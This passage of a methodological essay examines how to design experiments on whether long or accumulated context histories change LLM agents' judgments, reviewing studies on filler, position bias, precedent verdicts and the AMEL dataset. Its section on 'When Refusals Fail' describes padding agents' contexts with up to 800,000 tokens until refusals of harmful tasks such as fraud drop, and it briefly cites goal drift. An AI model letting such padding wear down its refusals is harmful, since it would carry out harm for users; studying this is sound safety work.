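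Shuffled text isn't neutral filler. Comparing it with the original shows what word order adds when vocabulary and length stay the same. If an agent refused as often after scrambled hostile emails as after real ones, the cause could be length, abusive vocabulary or the strangeness of scrambled text. Scrambled neutral emails of the same length would separate the effect of vocabulary from the other two.

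A single shuffle can also be unrepresentative. Barenholtz's main analysis used one random order for each passage and context length. When he averaged over 20 orders, the mean exponent of the decay stayed at 1.04, but the exponent for one collection changed by about 0.28. The study used short contexts and measured only prediction, so it offers a method for experiments on long histories but no evidence about how long histories change behaviour.

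Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that, across 18 models, performance at finding a planted sentence was better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent text. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long contexts work badly, though that matters less for a comparison of two fillers of equal length. Chroma does not explain the result. Perhaps the models attend more to coherent prose. An experimenter who pads only with coherent essays will attribute the additional harm to length.

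### Filler type as a factor

Because every filler has some defect, an experiment should use several unrelated fillers and cross filler type with length. This gives a separate estimate of the effect of length for each filler. The experimenter should claim an accumulation effect only if the behaviour changes in the same direction with every filler, by more than chance would explain.

For the shop, the fillers could be delivery emails, encyclopaedia articles and scrambled news reports. If lengthening the history with these raises refusals by 15, 14 and 12 points respectively, length is a plausible cause, and the experimenter should report the whole range. If the rises are 15, 1 and 0 points, something in the delivery emails is responsible, perhaps the way the agent answered them. Reporting only the average, about 5 points, would hide this difference.

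The test needs enough runs for each filler. With 100 runs per cell, a rise from 10% to 25% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it would be easy to detect. If the same 200 runs were divided among three fillers, the standard error for each would be about 9 points, and a real effect could easily seem absent.

Agreement between fillers is informative only if they have different defects, since three looped passages could all produce the same artefact. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) uses a good range of fillers: Korean prose, English text, symbolic noise and a meaningless list. Each brought the prompts to roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the trends in performance stayed much the same. *When Refusals Fail*, a 2025 agent benchmark, also varies the type of padding. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*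 (2026) reports little change when irrelevant text lengthened each item from about 136 to 326 tokens, but it uses only one kind of filler, so the result could be particular to that filler.

Llama's multiple-choice score fell by 19 to 24 points with essays, blank space in either position, and hidden filler. These fillers don't all share one defect, so the drop is reasonably good evidence for an effect of length. The contraction of Ada's persona is weaker evidence because it appeared with looped text but not with varied text of a similar length. Even consistent results across fillers can't show whether length acted through attention or distance, because visible filler between the refund policy and the request always changes both.

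## Where the key material stands

An experimenter who doesn't want filler between the refund policy and the request can put it somewhere else, but then something else moves. Suppose that b tokens come before the k tokens of key material, and a tokens come between them and the test question. Leaving out the question itself, the length of the context is

L = b + k + a.

If k stays the same, a longer context needs a larger b, a larger a, or both. "Position" can therefore mean several things:

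- Absolute position is b, the number of tokens before the key material.
- Relative position is b / (b + a), which runs from 0% at the start of the context to 100% at the end.
- Distance to the test question is a.
- Distance to the instructions depends on where the instructions are. If they open the context, as the refund policy does, this distance is roughly b. If they come with the question, it is roughly a.

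Take 500 key tokens at the midpoint of a 10,000-token context, with 4,750 tokens on each side. An experimenter who wants a 100,000-token context has to put 90,000 tokens of filler somewhere:

| | Tokens before | Tokens after | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| Half the filler on each side | 49,750 | 49,750 | 50% |
| All the filler before | 94,750 | 4,750 | 95% |
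| All the filler after | 4,750 | 94,750 | 5% |

Splitting the filler around the key material keeps that material in the middle of the context but makes it more than ten times as far from the question. Putting all the filler before the key material keeps the distance to the question fixed, and putting all the filler after it keeps the absolute position fixed, but both change the relative position. The three long contexts have the same length, the same amount of key material and the same share of it, so none of these can explain a difference in behaviour between them.

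Key material right before the question has a relative position of 100% and a distance of zero at every context length. If its influence still fades as the context grows, distance to the question isn't the cause. Material at the very start, such as the refund policy, keeps the same absolute and relative positions, but every added token moves it further from the question.

### Position effects in older and newer models

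Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens each. Only one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position in the list. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage was at the start or end of the list and lowest when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it had only the right passage. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%, its score with no passages. Length can't explain the shape, because it is the same along each curve. Distance to the question can't explain it alone, because accuracy was also high at the start of the list, the furthest point from the question.

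The dip is much shallower in recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage test with five positions and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a U-shaped curve. Models that reason at length before answering scored more evenly across positions.

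A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and the highest of five scores will usually exceed the lowest even if position has no effect. The newer test may also be easier. Liu and colleagues filled the list with the wrong passages that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset. So better models probably don't account for all of the improvement.

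Twenty short passages are also a small context beside the shop's 80,000 tokens. In much longer contexts, whether accuracy dips in the middle depends on the model. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports no such dip for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in Balzac's fiction at ten relative positions and ten lengths, up to the limit of each model's context window. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated the facts almost perfectly from any position. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U-shape, and it correctly answered only about half of the questions that required an inference when the facts were in the middle.

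These curves average over all ten lengths at each relative position. For Gemini, the midpoint is 50,000 tokens from the question in the shortest context and 500,000 in the longest, so its flat curve covers an enormous range of distances. For Claude and ChatGPT the averages can't separate relative position from distance. The full grid could, since it includes contexts of different lengths with the facts equally far from the question. (It has another problem, though. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter contexts by summarising the fiction, so the kind of filler changes with the length.)

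Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer better evidence about distance. They put short logic puzzles at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the input length from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. The six open models had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the input filled up to about half the window, the models did worst with the puzzle in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy on puzzles at the start fell to or below the level for the middle, while accuracy on puzzles at the end held steady.

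As the input grows, a puzzle at the start or the end keeps the same relative position, but only a puzzle at the start gets further from the question. Scores stayed steady for puzzles at the end, which suggests that added length by itself did little harm on these puzzles and that most of the harm came from distance. Du and colleagues did find losses with blank space ahead of the evidence, but their filler, tasks and models were different, so neither result establishes the general effect of length at a fixed distance.

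Veseli and colleagues also paired each puzzle with a question that only required finding a fact in the text. Depending on the model, accuracy on the puzzles was 72% to 82% when the model got that question right and 35% to 52% when it got it wrong. Guessing would give about 50%. Position affected puzzle accuracy much less when the model had answered the simpler question correctly, so it seems to affect mainly whether a model finds the material. In the shop, the agent would then lose track of the policy rather than become harsher.

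Position can matter more when a model has to choose between things than when it has to find one, so similar accuracy at every position on a retrieval test is a poor reason to ignore position in a test of judgment. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models picked promising candidates from a long list of steels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions, though the effect was much weaker with small batches of candidates. Li and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points between positions in English but by 20.8 in Chinese.

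The mixture of tasks in training may explain why models differ so much. A later paper also called *Lost in the Middle* (2025), by Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, attributes the U-shape to this mixture. Some tasks require information from anywhere in the text, which favours the start, and others mostly require recent information, which favours the end. On this account, the model hasn't lost what is in the middle, and a different mixture would produce a different curve.

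### Padding around a harmful task

These experiments test whether a model finds or picks the right thing, while *When Refusals Fail*, by Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, tests whether an agent agrees to do something harmful. It uses AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools, such as a web search, and a task of several steps, which may be harmful (for example, fraud or disinformation) or benign. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest form of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would be more likely to come from the padding. They recorded how often the agent refused and scored how much of the task it completed, so a high score on a harmful task means that the agent did the harm.

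The padding was up to 200,000 tokens long, or up to 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. There were four types: random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the type of harm, and descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was instructed to ignore. The padding came before or after the description of the agent's own task.

With random tokens after the task, the results were as follows:

| | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
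|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 | 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | about 80% to 10% or 40% at 200,000 | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | slightly lower at first, then a jump near the limit | falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | very high throughout | stable up to 10,000, no longer tests |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper reports its refusal rate at 200,000 tokens inconsistently. The rate is about 10% in the abstract but half the initial 80% in the results section, so refusals fell by either about 70 or 40 percentage points. The paper also gives both 10,000 and 50,000 tokens as the point where GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate starts to rise.

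Grok's score on benign tasks fell to zero as the context grew, with most of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks collapsed over the same range. The refusal rates alone therefore don't show that a long context wore down its safety training, because an agent that can't complete a harmless task hasn't become more willing to do harm in any useful sense. The benign tasks serve the same purpose here as the weak refund requests.

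For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures allow a rough separation of lost ability from extra refusals. Its benign score halved, and the proportion of harmful tasks that it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to about 60%. If the two losses are independent and a refused task scores nothing, its score on harmful tasks should fall to

0.5 × 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32

of the original. The actual fall was about threefold, so the two losses together are enough to explain it. The assumptions are crude, because an agent that refuses halfway through keeps credit for the steps it has completed. At 800,000 tokens, refusals were lower than at 200,000 but ability had fallen further, so the two don't simply rise and fall together.

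It is also unclear what causes the extra refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of them. GPT-4.1-nano also acted as judge and labelled its own refusals. The researchers used a different judge with a stricter prompt for GPT-5, because the usual judge missed cases in which GPT-5 deflected the request by offering a harmless alternative. GPT-5's refusal rate therefore isn't directly comparable with the others.

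All the curves in the table come from padding placed after the task, which is a more basic limitation for studying drift. This order matches a user who gives an agent a task and then pastes in a huge amount of text. Late in a long session, an agent's history comes before the new request.

Hadeliya and colleagues tested that order with GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. Scores on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the random tokens came before the task than when they came after it. If the task description is the key material, N tokens of padding give b = N and a = 0 when placed before it, and b = 0 and a = N when placed after it. Length, amount and share are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the arrangement. Hadeliya and colleagues attribute it to the large gap that padding after the task puts between the instructions and their execution. This fits what Veseli and colleagues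 found, but the order also determines whether the agent reads its task or random tokens last. Because the comparison covers only harmful tasks, it can't show how much of the difference comes from ability and how much from refusal.

The type of padding mattered too, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. When the padding came after the task, the model scored highest with fiction, followed by related factual text, random tokens, and then descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such ranking. This comparison also used only harmful tasks, and the descriptions of other tasks included harmful requests, which may themselves have prompted refusals.

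### Three missing cells

Four types of padding and two positions make eight combinations, and Hadeliya and colleagues ran five of them:

| | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Fiction | No | Yes |
| Related factual text | No | Yes |
| Other tasks | No | Yes |

This factorial design is incomplete because some of its cells are empty. The experiment gives the simple effect of position for random tokens, but not the main effect over all four types, and it can't show whether type and position interact.

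Suppose that at some length an agent scores 60% with random tokens before the task, 40% with random tokens after it, and 20% with other tasks after it. If type and position don't interact, other tasks before it should give

20 + (60 − 40) = 40%.

The true figure could just as easily be 20% or 60%. An interaction is quite likely, because the agent currently reads its own task first, under an instruction to complete only that one. If the other tasks were moved from the end to the start, it would read many pages of requests before reaching its own, and the instruction would need different wording.

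Fitting a statistical model to the five scores wouldn't help. A model without interactions has five unknowns: one baseline score, three differences between padding types and one difference between positions. It would fit the five scores perfectly even if type and position interact, so the fit can't test whether they do. Running one more cell would make a test possible, but only for the type of padding in that cell.

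Cells are often missing because runs are expensive. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of their full set of experiments on one commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo, at about $10,000. Statisticians also leave cells out deliberately in fractional factorial designs, choosing the remaining cells so that they still give the main effects if certain interactions are absent. This is reasonable when there are grounds for assuming that those interactions are absent, but there don't seem to be any for padding.

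Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested all 200 combinations of ten lengths, ten positions and two prompts, one of which told the model to say so if the answer wasn't in the text. This instruction lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's average accuracy at repeating facts from 96.4% to 90.3% across all lengths and positions, and from 89% to 72% at the longest length. The failures were concentrated in the middle and later positions, once the context exceeded 60% of the window. An incomplete grid that covered only short contexts would have shown almost no harm from the instruction.

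*When Refusals Fail* has another gap in its design. It varies whether the task is harmful or benign, but not the valence of the text accumulated around the task, which is what matters for the shop. The padding made of other tasks mixed harmful and benign requests. To vary its valence, Hadeliya and colleagues would have needed one cell with only harmful requests and another, equally long, with only benign ones.

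*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varies the position and prevalence of harmful text within a long context, but it measures whether models detect that text, not whether the text changes how they behave on other tasks. A model could detect every insult in a day's email and remain just as willing to grant a refund, or it could become harsher even though it missed most of them.

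## Changing what the history says while holding its length

Measuring the effect of valence requires at least two histories of equal length and opposite valence. For the shop, these could be 200 hostile emails and 200 friendly ones.

One way to change what a history says while holding its length is to write every email twice, once as a complaint and once as praise. "The kettle leaked within a week and your last reply was useless" becomes "The kettle still works after a year and your last reply was useful". The two versions share a topic, a sentence structure and a place in the history. The experimenter should also match their lengths in tokens, preferably email by email. If only the totals match, the two versions of an email may be at different distances from the test question.

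The agent's replies need the same care, because an agent will probably apologise to hostile customers and thank friendly ones, and may refund one group more often. The histories would then differ both in what the customers wrote and in what the agent did. Giving every email the same noncommittal reply keeps the agent's conduct constant, but 200 identical replies give the model a pattern to continue.

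### Verdicts and facts

When the history consists of past decisions, the experimenter can keep the facts of each case and reverse only the decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with refund and claim requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three similar past cases, each with its facts and a recorded decision. They chose close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some tries and denied in others when it had no past cases.

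In one example, a customer wants a refund for a co-op game bought nine days earlier, because an update removed the co-op mode. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, and the customer has played for three. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the context included three near-copies of the request marked as denied, and in all six when the same three were marked as approved. The two contexts differed only in three short decision lines, so length can't explain the result.

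Across 65 requests under nine public policies, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7.

Some flipped verdicts are wrong, though, so a model might respond to the errors instead of the direction. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote two sets of past cases for each request, one with facts that support approval and one with facts that support denial, and showed each set once with approvals and once with denials. Each verdict is correct for one set and wrong for the other, so averaging over the sets separates the effect of the verdict's direction from the effect of its correctness.

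They also showed the cases without any decisions. DeepSeek then approved the request 26.2 points less often after cases whose facts supported approval than after cases whose facts supported denial. One explanation they offer is that the request looks weaker by comparison, because three hours of play stands out next to customers who all played for less than two.

An experimenter can also build positive and negative histories by picking cases that deserve different verdicts and judging all of them correctly. This avoids errors, but it changes verdicts and facts together. If the two effects simply add up, replacing three correct denials with three correct approvals should raise DeepSeek's approval rate by

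41.7 − 26.2 = 15.5 points.

That would look like one modest effect, but it is the difference between two large ones. The combined effect can also change sign. In a separate run, the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing their decisions to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points, while facts that supported approval still lowered it by 22. The sum is −13 points, so a history of correct approvals would make approval less likely.

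### Intensity, relevance and agreement

Mirrored histories should differ in valence, which is whether a text is positive or negative, but match in intensity, which is how strong it is. A threat of legal action and a brief thank-you have opposite valence, but the threat is also far more intense. Mirrored histories should instead pair threats with lavish praise and mild complaints with mild thanks. No scale can compare the intensity of a threat and a compliment exactly, so the match will be rough, but human raters can at least catch the worst mismatches.

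The friendly history also helps to show how much of an effect is due to direction. Suppose that three long histories of equal length give these refusal rates: 25% after neutral emails, 75% after hostile ones and 35% after friendly ones. Half the gap between hostile and friendly is the part that depends on direction:

(75 − 35) / 2 = 20 points.

The part that the two histories share is their average minus the neutral rate:

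(75 + 35) / 2 − 25 = 30 points.

Hostile emails exceed neutral ones by 50 points, and friendly emails exceed them by 30. Hostility itself therefore can't be the cause of the 30 points the two share. Perhaps any emotional language has this effect. An experimenter who didn't include the friendly history would attribute all 50 points to hostility.

Relevance is how closely the content relates to the test question. Angry emails that demand refunds are more relevant to the next refund request than angry emails about parking outside the shop. If the hostile emails are about refunds and the friendly ones praise the staff, relevance changes along with valence. Relevance can matter a great deal. In the separate run by Yao and colleagues, the recorded decisions had an effect of 43 points with near-copies of the test request and 9 points with near-copies of a different request.

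A history agrees with a test item when it favours the item's correct answer. A history of refusals therefore agrees with a weak refund request, which should be refused, and disagrees with a strong one. Suppose that every test request is strong, and the agent refuses fewer of them after a history of approvals. The history may have made the agent more likely to approve any request, or the examples may have shown it how to apply the policy. Testing weak requests too would distinguish these explanations, because a general shift towards approval would reduce refusals of weak requests, while a better grasp of the policy would increase them.

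### Why one baseline isn't enough

The experiment needs a neutral history to separate the effect of hostility from that of length, and a fresh copy with an empty context to measure the effect of having any history at all. Suppose the agent refuses 75% of requests after hostile emails and 70% after neutral emails of the same length. Without the fresh copy, the experimenter would report that history adds 5 percentage points. If a fresh copy refuses 10%, then even the neutral history adds 60 points, and comparing the two histories would miss this increase because it occurs in both.

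If an experiment has both an empty and a neutral baseline, the difference between them is the effect of having a history, and the difference between the neutral and hostile histories is the effect of valence at a fixed length. The first difference still combines several causes, including length and any defects in the filler.

A "neutral" history can mean one that contains no judgements, such as a day of questions about delivery times, or one whose judgements cancel out, such as a history with 100 approvals and 100 refusals. The second kind favours neither approval nor refusal overall, but it still contains 200 examples of the agent judging requests, and these could change how the agent judges the next one.

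In one experiment, Yao and colleagues used two baselines without past cases. In the first, the model received only the policy and the request. In the second, it also received the result of a database search that had found nothing. Comparing the two shows whether the search itself affects the decision.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical contexts

*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that included most of these controls. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-2 and five versions of OPT, all small by current standards. Each test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and the model was right if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. They put the same context in front of both sentences and lengthened it to about 1,000 tokens.

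The experiment crossed context length with two other factors. The first was valence, meaning whether the context sentences were grammatical or ungrammatical. The second was a form of relevance, meaning whether they came from the same set of constructions as the test pair (for example, subject-verb agreement) or from other sets. The context sentences came from the same kind of near-identical pairs as the test sentences, so a grammatical context and an ungrammatical one could be very similar in everything else. Each model also judged the test pairs with no context and with unrelated Wikipedia text, as empty and neutral baselines.

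On BLiMP, the larger of two grammar benchmarks, accuracy changed by roughly these amounts from the empty baseline:

| | Same construction | Other constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical context | up by 15 points or more | up by 5 points at most |
| Ungrammatical context | down by 50 to 80 points | down by 20 points at most |

Wikipedia text had no significant effect at any length. Contexts from the benchmark had larger effects as they got longer, especially when their construction matched the test pair's.

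After a long run of ungrammatical sentences of the matching kind, accuracy fell far below 50%. A confused model would approach 50%, so these models had come to prefer the ungrammatical sentence. The drop is therefore a content effect and not a general loss of ability, which is hard to rule out in the experiments on refusals.

Ungrammatical contexts seem to influence accuracy much more than grammatical ones do, but the limits of the accuracy scale explain at least part of the difference. Accuracy can fall by 80 points only if it starts at 80% or higher, and from there it can rise by at most 20 points.

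Sinha and colleagues suggest that length may matter here only because a longer context contains more matching sentences. The Wikipedia result fits this explanation, since that text has no matching sentences. But the comparison changes more than relevance, because Wikipedia also differs from the benchmark in vocabulary and sentence length, and the researchers didn't test an ungrammatical version of it.

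They also checked whether the models were only copying a sentence template. Adding adverbs, extra clauses or a quotation frame to the context sentences weakened the effects only slightly.

### Twelve models and a history of verdicts

These models only compared the probabilities of two sentences. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", varied length and valence in a task closer to the shop's, in which chat models judge one item after another. It is a single-author preprint from a company.

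The models answered one yes-or-no question in each of three domains: whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each domain had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. A test item came either on its own or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns with verdicts on other items from the same domain. In these histories, 90% of the verdicts were "no", 90% were "yes", or the two were balanced. (Five turns can't be split exactly in either proportion, so the shortest histories only approximate it.)

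Three kinds of history at four lengths, plus the empty baseline, make 13 conditions for each item. With 63 items and ten runs per condition, a complete set is 8,190 calls per model. The dataset has 84,088 calls to 12 models, with only partial data for the two Gemini models.

The design fully crosses length with valence, and the share of "no" verdicts stays the same as the history grows. Every verdict in the histories is correct, so verdicts and facts vary together. A history with mostly "no" verdicts also contains mostly bad code, rude comments or unhealthy meals.

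For each condition, Sid-Ali calculated a bias score:

score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer with no history).

The target answer is "no" for the mostly-no and balanced histories and "yes" for the mostly-yes ones. By this formula, a negative score after a mostly-no history means that "no" became less common, so "yes" became more common. Yet most of the paper describes negative scores as shifts towards "no". The two readings give opposite results for two of the three histories:

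| History | Score | Change in P(yes) by the formula | Change in P(yes) by the paper's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | +0.113 | −0.113 |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +0.101 | −0.101 |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | +0.053 | +0.053 |

By the formula, all three histories made "yes" more likely. A balanced history raised the probability of "yes" by about 10 points, and switching from mostly-yes to mostly-no verdicts raised it by another 6. The presence of a history is therefore the main cause. Valence has a smaller effect in the unexpected direction, with approval more likely after mostly-no verdicts.

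According to the description, a balanced history lowered "yes" answers by 10 points, and switching from mostly-yes to mostly-no verdicts lowered them by 16.6. From this, Sid-Ali concludes that valence is the main cause and that models follow the verdicts before them.

### Which direction is right

Several results favour the formula. In one, Sid-Ali measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano gave to "Yes" as the first token of its answer in the code-review task. The average was 0.13 with no history, and it rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. This measurement doesn't use the bias score, so a mistake about the target can't explain the sign of the change.

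An appendix also works through five examples, including a forum comment that calls a company terrible and its chief executive shameful. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment inappropriate in all ten runs with no history, and appropriate in all ten after ten mostly-no turns. The comment's score is −1.00, which the appendix correctly describes as a move away from the history's verdict. The formula and the examples agree, so the mistake is probably in the description elsewhere. All five examples come from this one model, but the other models' scores were presumably calculated the same way.

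The results of Yao and colleagues make the unexpected direction in AMEL less surprising. In their study, past cases about a different request had a weak effect through their verdicts and a stronger, opposite effect through their facts. The earlier items in AMEL are also different cases from the one being judged, so a mediocre piece of code may look better after nine very bad ones. This support is only indirect, because Yao and colleagues retrieved three past cases while AMEL used whole conversations.

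The sign of the effect is easy to misread. The project's public repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, summarises an earlier version of the analysis as "Assimilation, not contrast", meaning that models moved towards the prevailing verdict whatever verdict the item deserved. The later paper reports that models moved towards the prevailing verdict only when it matched the item's coded answer, and away from it otherwise.

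Those two patterns are the same change under the formula. The score was about +0.05 when the prevailing verdict matched the coded answer and −0.11 when it didn't, so the models moved towards the coded answer in both cases. Sid-Ali coded the borderline items as "yes", which makes 14 of the 21 answers in each domain "yes". A general rise in "yes" would therefore produce both scores, as long as the clearly bad items stayed at "no". Those items did stay at "no", since their average score was close to zero. This may happen because a fresh model is too strict about a vague standard such as "production-ready", and a set of correct examples shows it the right threshold.

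The dataset in chutapp's repository could show the direction for every model. Each record contains the type of history and the "yes" or "no" answer, so anyone can count the "yes" answers in each condition without using the score.

### Results that hold under both readings

The score for a balanced history is 0.101 from zero under either reading, so earlier judgements change later ones even when the earlier ones are balanced. The balanced and mostly-no scores differ by only 0.012, so raising the proportion of "no" verdicts from half to 90% made almost no difference on average, whichever way the models moved.

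Sid-Ali also reports that negative histories have 1.52 times as strong an effect as positive ones. This ratio compares the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs, so the arithmetic is still correct. But if both kinds of history made "yes" more likely, the ratio can't show that rejections push a model harder towards rejection.

A more serious problem is that the headline average pools scores with different targets, so a rise in "yes" counts as negative after two kinds of history and positive after the third. By the formula, "yes" rose by an average of 8.9 points across the three, but averaging the scores gives −0.054, which measures neither the effect of having a history nor the effect of valence.

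Borderline judgements seem easier to move, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Sid-Ali reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item at baseline and the size of its score. Some correlation would appear even if histories had no effect, because comparing ten runs with another ten gives an average difference of about 0.18 by chance when a model says "yes" half the time, and no difference when it always gives the same answer. The signed scores are better evidence because this noise tends to cancel in them. They averaged about −0.13 for the most uncertain items and −0.04 for the items on which the model always gave the same answer.

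The baseline may also be slightly off. The parser couldn't read 9.7% of the answers given without a history as "yes" or "no", compared with 6% to 7% of those given with one. Perhaps a history of short verdicts makes the model more likely to answer in that form.

In the main experiment, answering "no" always rejects the item. To separate the effect of the word "no" from the effect of rejection, Sid-Ali also asked GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" approved the item. With 21 items per model, none of the differences between mostly-no and mostly-yes histories was statistically significant under either question, so this test can't separate the two effects. A test of sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was also inconclusive.

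Sid-Ali recommends a fresh context for each important judgement, or a balanced order when that is impractical. A fresh context removes any effect of earlier turns, whatever its direction. The case for balancing is weaker, because balanced histories moved the answers about as much as mostly-no histories did.

In a separate test, three models judged all 21 items in one conversation, with their own answers as the history. The average score against fresh contexts was −0.015 when the items were sorted from good to bad and −0.116 when they alternated, so the alternating order moved the answers further from the fresh ones, although shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled in the sorted order. Sid-Ali favours the alternating order because "no" became steadily more common in the sorted one. But the sorted items also got steadily worse, and Sid-Ali acknowledges in an appendix that the test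 can't separate the effect of worsening items from an effect of the history.

### Five turns, fifty turns and where they stand

Fifty turns had practically the same effect as five. The pooled slope was −0.00005 per turn, or about −0.002 over the extra 45 turns. As before, pooling could hide a trend, because a growing tendency to say "yes" would partly cancel out. But the correlations between length and score were also tiny within each type of history: 0.019 for mostly-no, 0.029 for mostly-yes and −0.049 for balanced. Only the last was statistically significant.

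This null result doesn't depend on the direction of the score, but it does depend on the range of history lengths. No history tested was between zero and five turns long, where all of the change seems to happen. Fifty short items are also probably much less text than a day of the shop's email. The result also doesn't settle whether length or content matters more in other tasks. In a 2025 study, context length mattered more than the harmfulness of the filler.

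Sid-Ali next tested whether the position of the biased turns matters. In the code-review task, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B received five mostly-no turns among 45 balanced ones, with the five placed at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The scores were nearly identical across the three placements, and Sid-Ali concludes that position is irrelevant and that any five biased turns are enough.

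The balanced histories from the main experiment undermine this conclusion. These are the scores for the same two models and the same task:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 mostly-no turns at the start, 45 balanced | −0.36 |
| 5 mostly-no turns at the end, 45 balanced | −0.39 |
| 5 mostly-no turns spread out, 45 balanced | −0.38 |
| 50 balanced turns | −0.30 (Nano), −0.45 (Llama) |

The two scores for balanced turns alone average −0.375, almost the same as the scores with five biased turns among them. The biased turns had no visible effect in any position, as one would expect, because five mostly-no turns raise the proportion of "no" verdicts in a 50-turn history only from 50% to about 54%. The test could therefore hardly have detected an effect of moving them. The result is compatible with position being irrelevant, but also with position mattering a great deal for turns that do have an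 effect.

### Filler without verdicts

Balanced turns were a poor background for the placement test because they move the answers so much themselves. To find out why, Sid-Ali replaced all 50 with factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The test items, models and number of turns stayed the same:

| | 50 balanced verdicts | 50 factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 |
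| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

The difference was statistically significant in both models. Nano's score with factual filler could easily be noise, but Llama's probably reflects a real effect, perhaps of length or of this particular filler.

The comparison shows that a history of judgements has a larger effect than a history of facts. Sid-Ali concludes that the shift after balanced histories is mostly "a polarity-of-history effect", but that can't be right, because a balanced history has no prevailing polarity.

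The two histories have the same number of turns, but the balanced one probably contains far more tokens, since a code snippet is usually much longer than a question about a capital city. Length is still unlikely to explain the difference, because in the same two models only five mostly-no turns gave an average score of −0.32, compared with about −0.12 for 50 factual turns.

The factual filler removed both the verdicts and the code, so the balanced history might change the answers either because the model has judged 50 items or because it has 50 pieces of code to compare with the next one. Keeping the same code snippets but asking a question that needs no judgement, such as which programming language each is in, would remove the verdicts and leave the topic and nearly all of the length unchanged. Putting five mostly-no turns among 45 of these language-question turns would also make the placement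 test more likely to detect an effect of position.

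## Dose-response curves over context size

A dose-response curve plots behaviour against the amount of context or of key material. It shows where behaviour changes and whether it is still changing at the longest history tested, whereas comparing two history lengths gives only the size of the change between them. In Sid-Ali's experiment, fifty earlier verdicts affected the models no more than five did, but nobody tested one to four.

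*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measures how far agents stray from their goal in simulations of 16 and 32 steps, and reports more drift at 32 steps for most models. Two lengths are too few to show whether the drift built up steadily or the whole difference appeared at step 17.

The neutral row of the refund table also has only two points: 10% refusals after ten emails and 25% after 200. Very different curves pass through both:

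| Shape | After 50 emails | After 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13% | 88% |
| Logarithmic | 18% | 33% |
| Power law starting at zero | 16% | 41% |
| Saturating, complete by 50 emails | 25% | 25% |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 emails | 10% | 25% |

A shop owner who wants to know what happens after 1,000 emails could get any answer from 25% to 88%.

### Shapes and what might cause them

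Let x be the dose and y the behaviour, such as a refusal rate. The other letters are constants that the experimenter estimates from the data.

- Linear: y = a + bx. Every email adds the same amount, as if each acted independently of the rest. A refusal rate can't follow this curve for long, because it can't exceed 100%.
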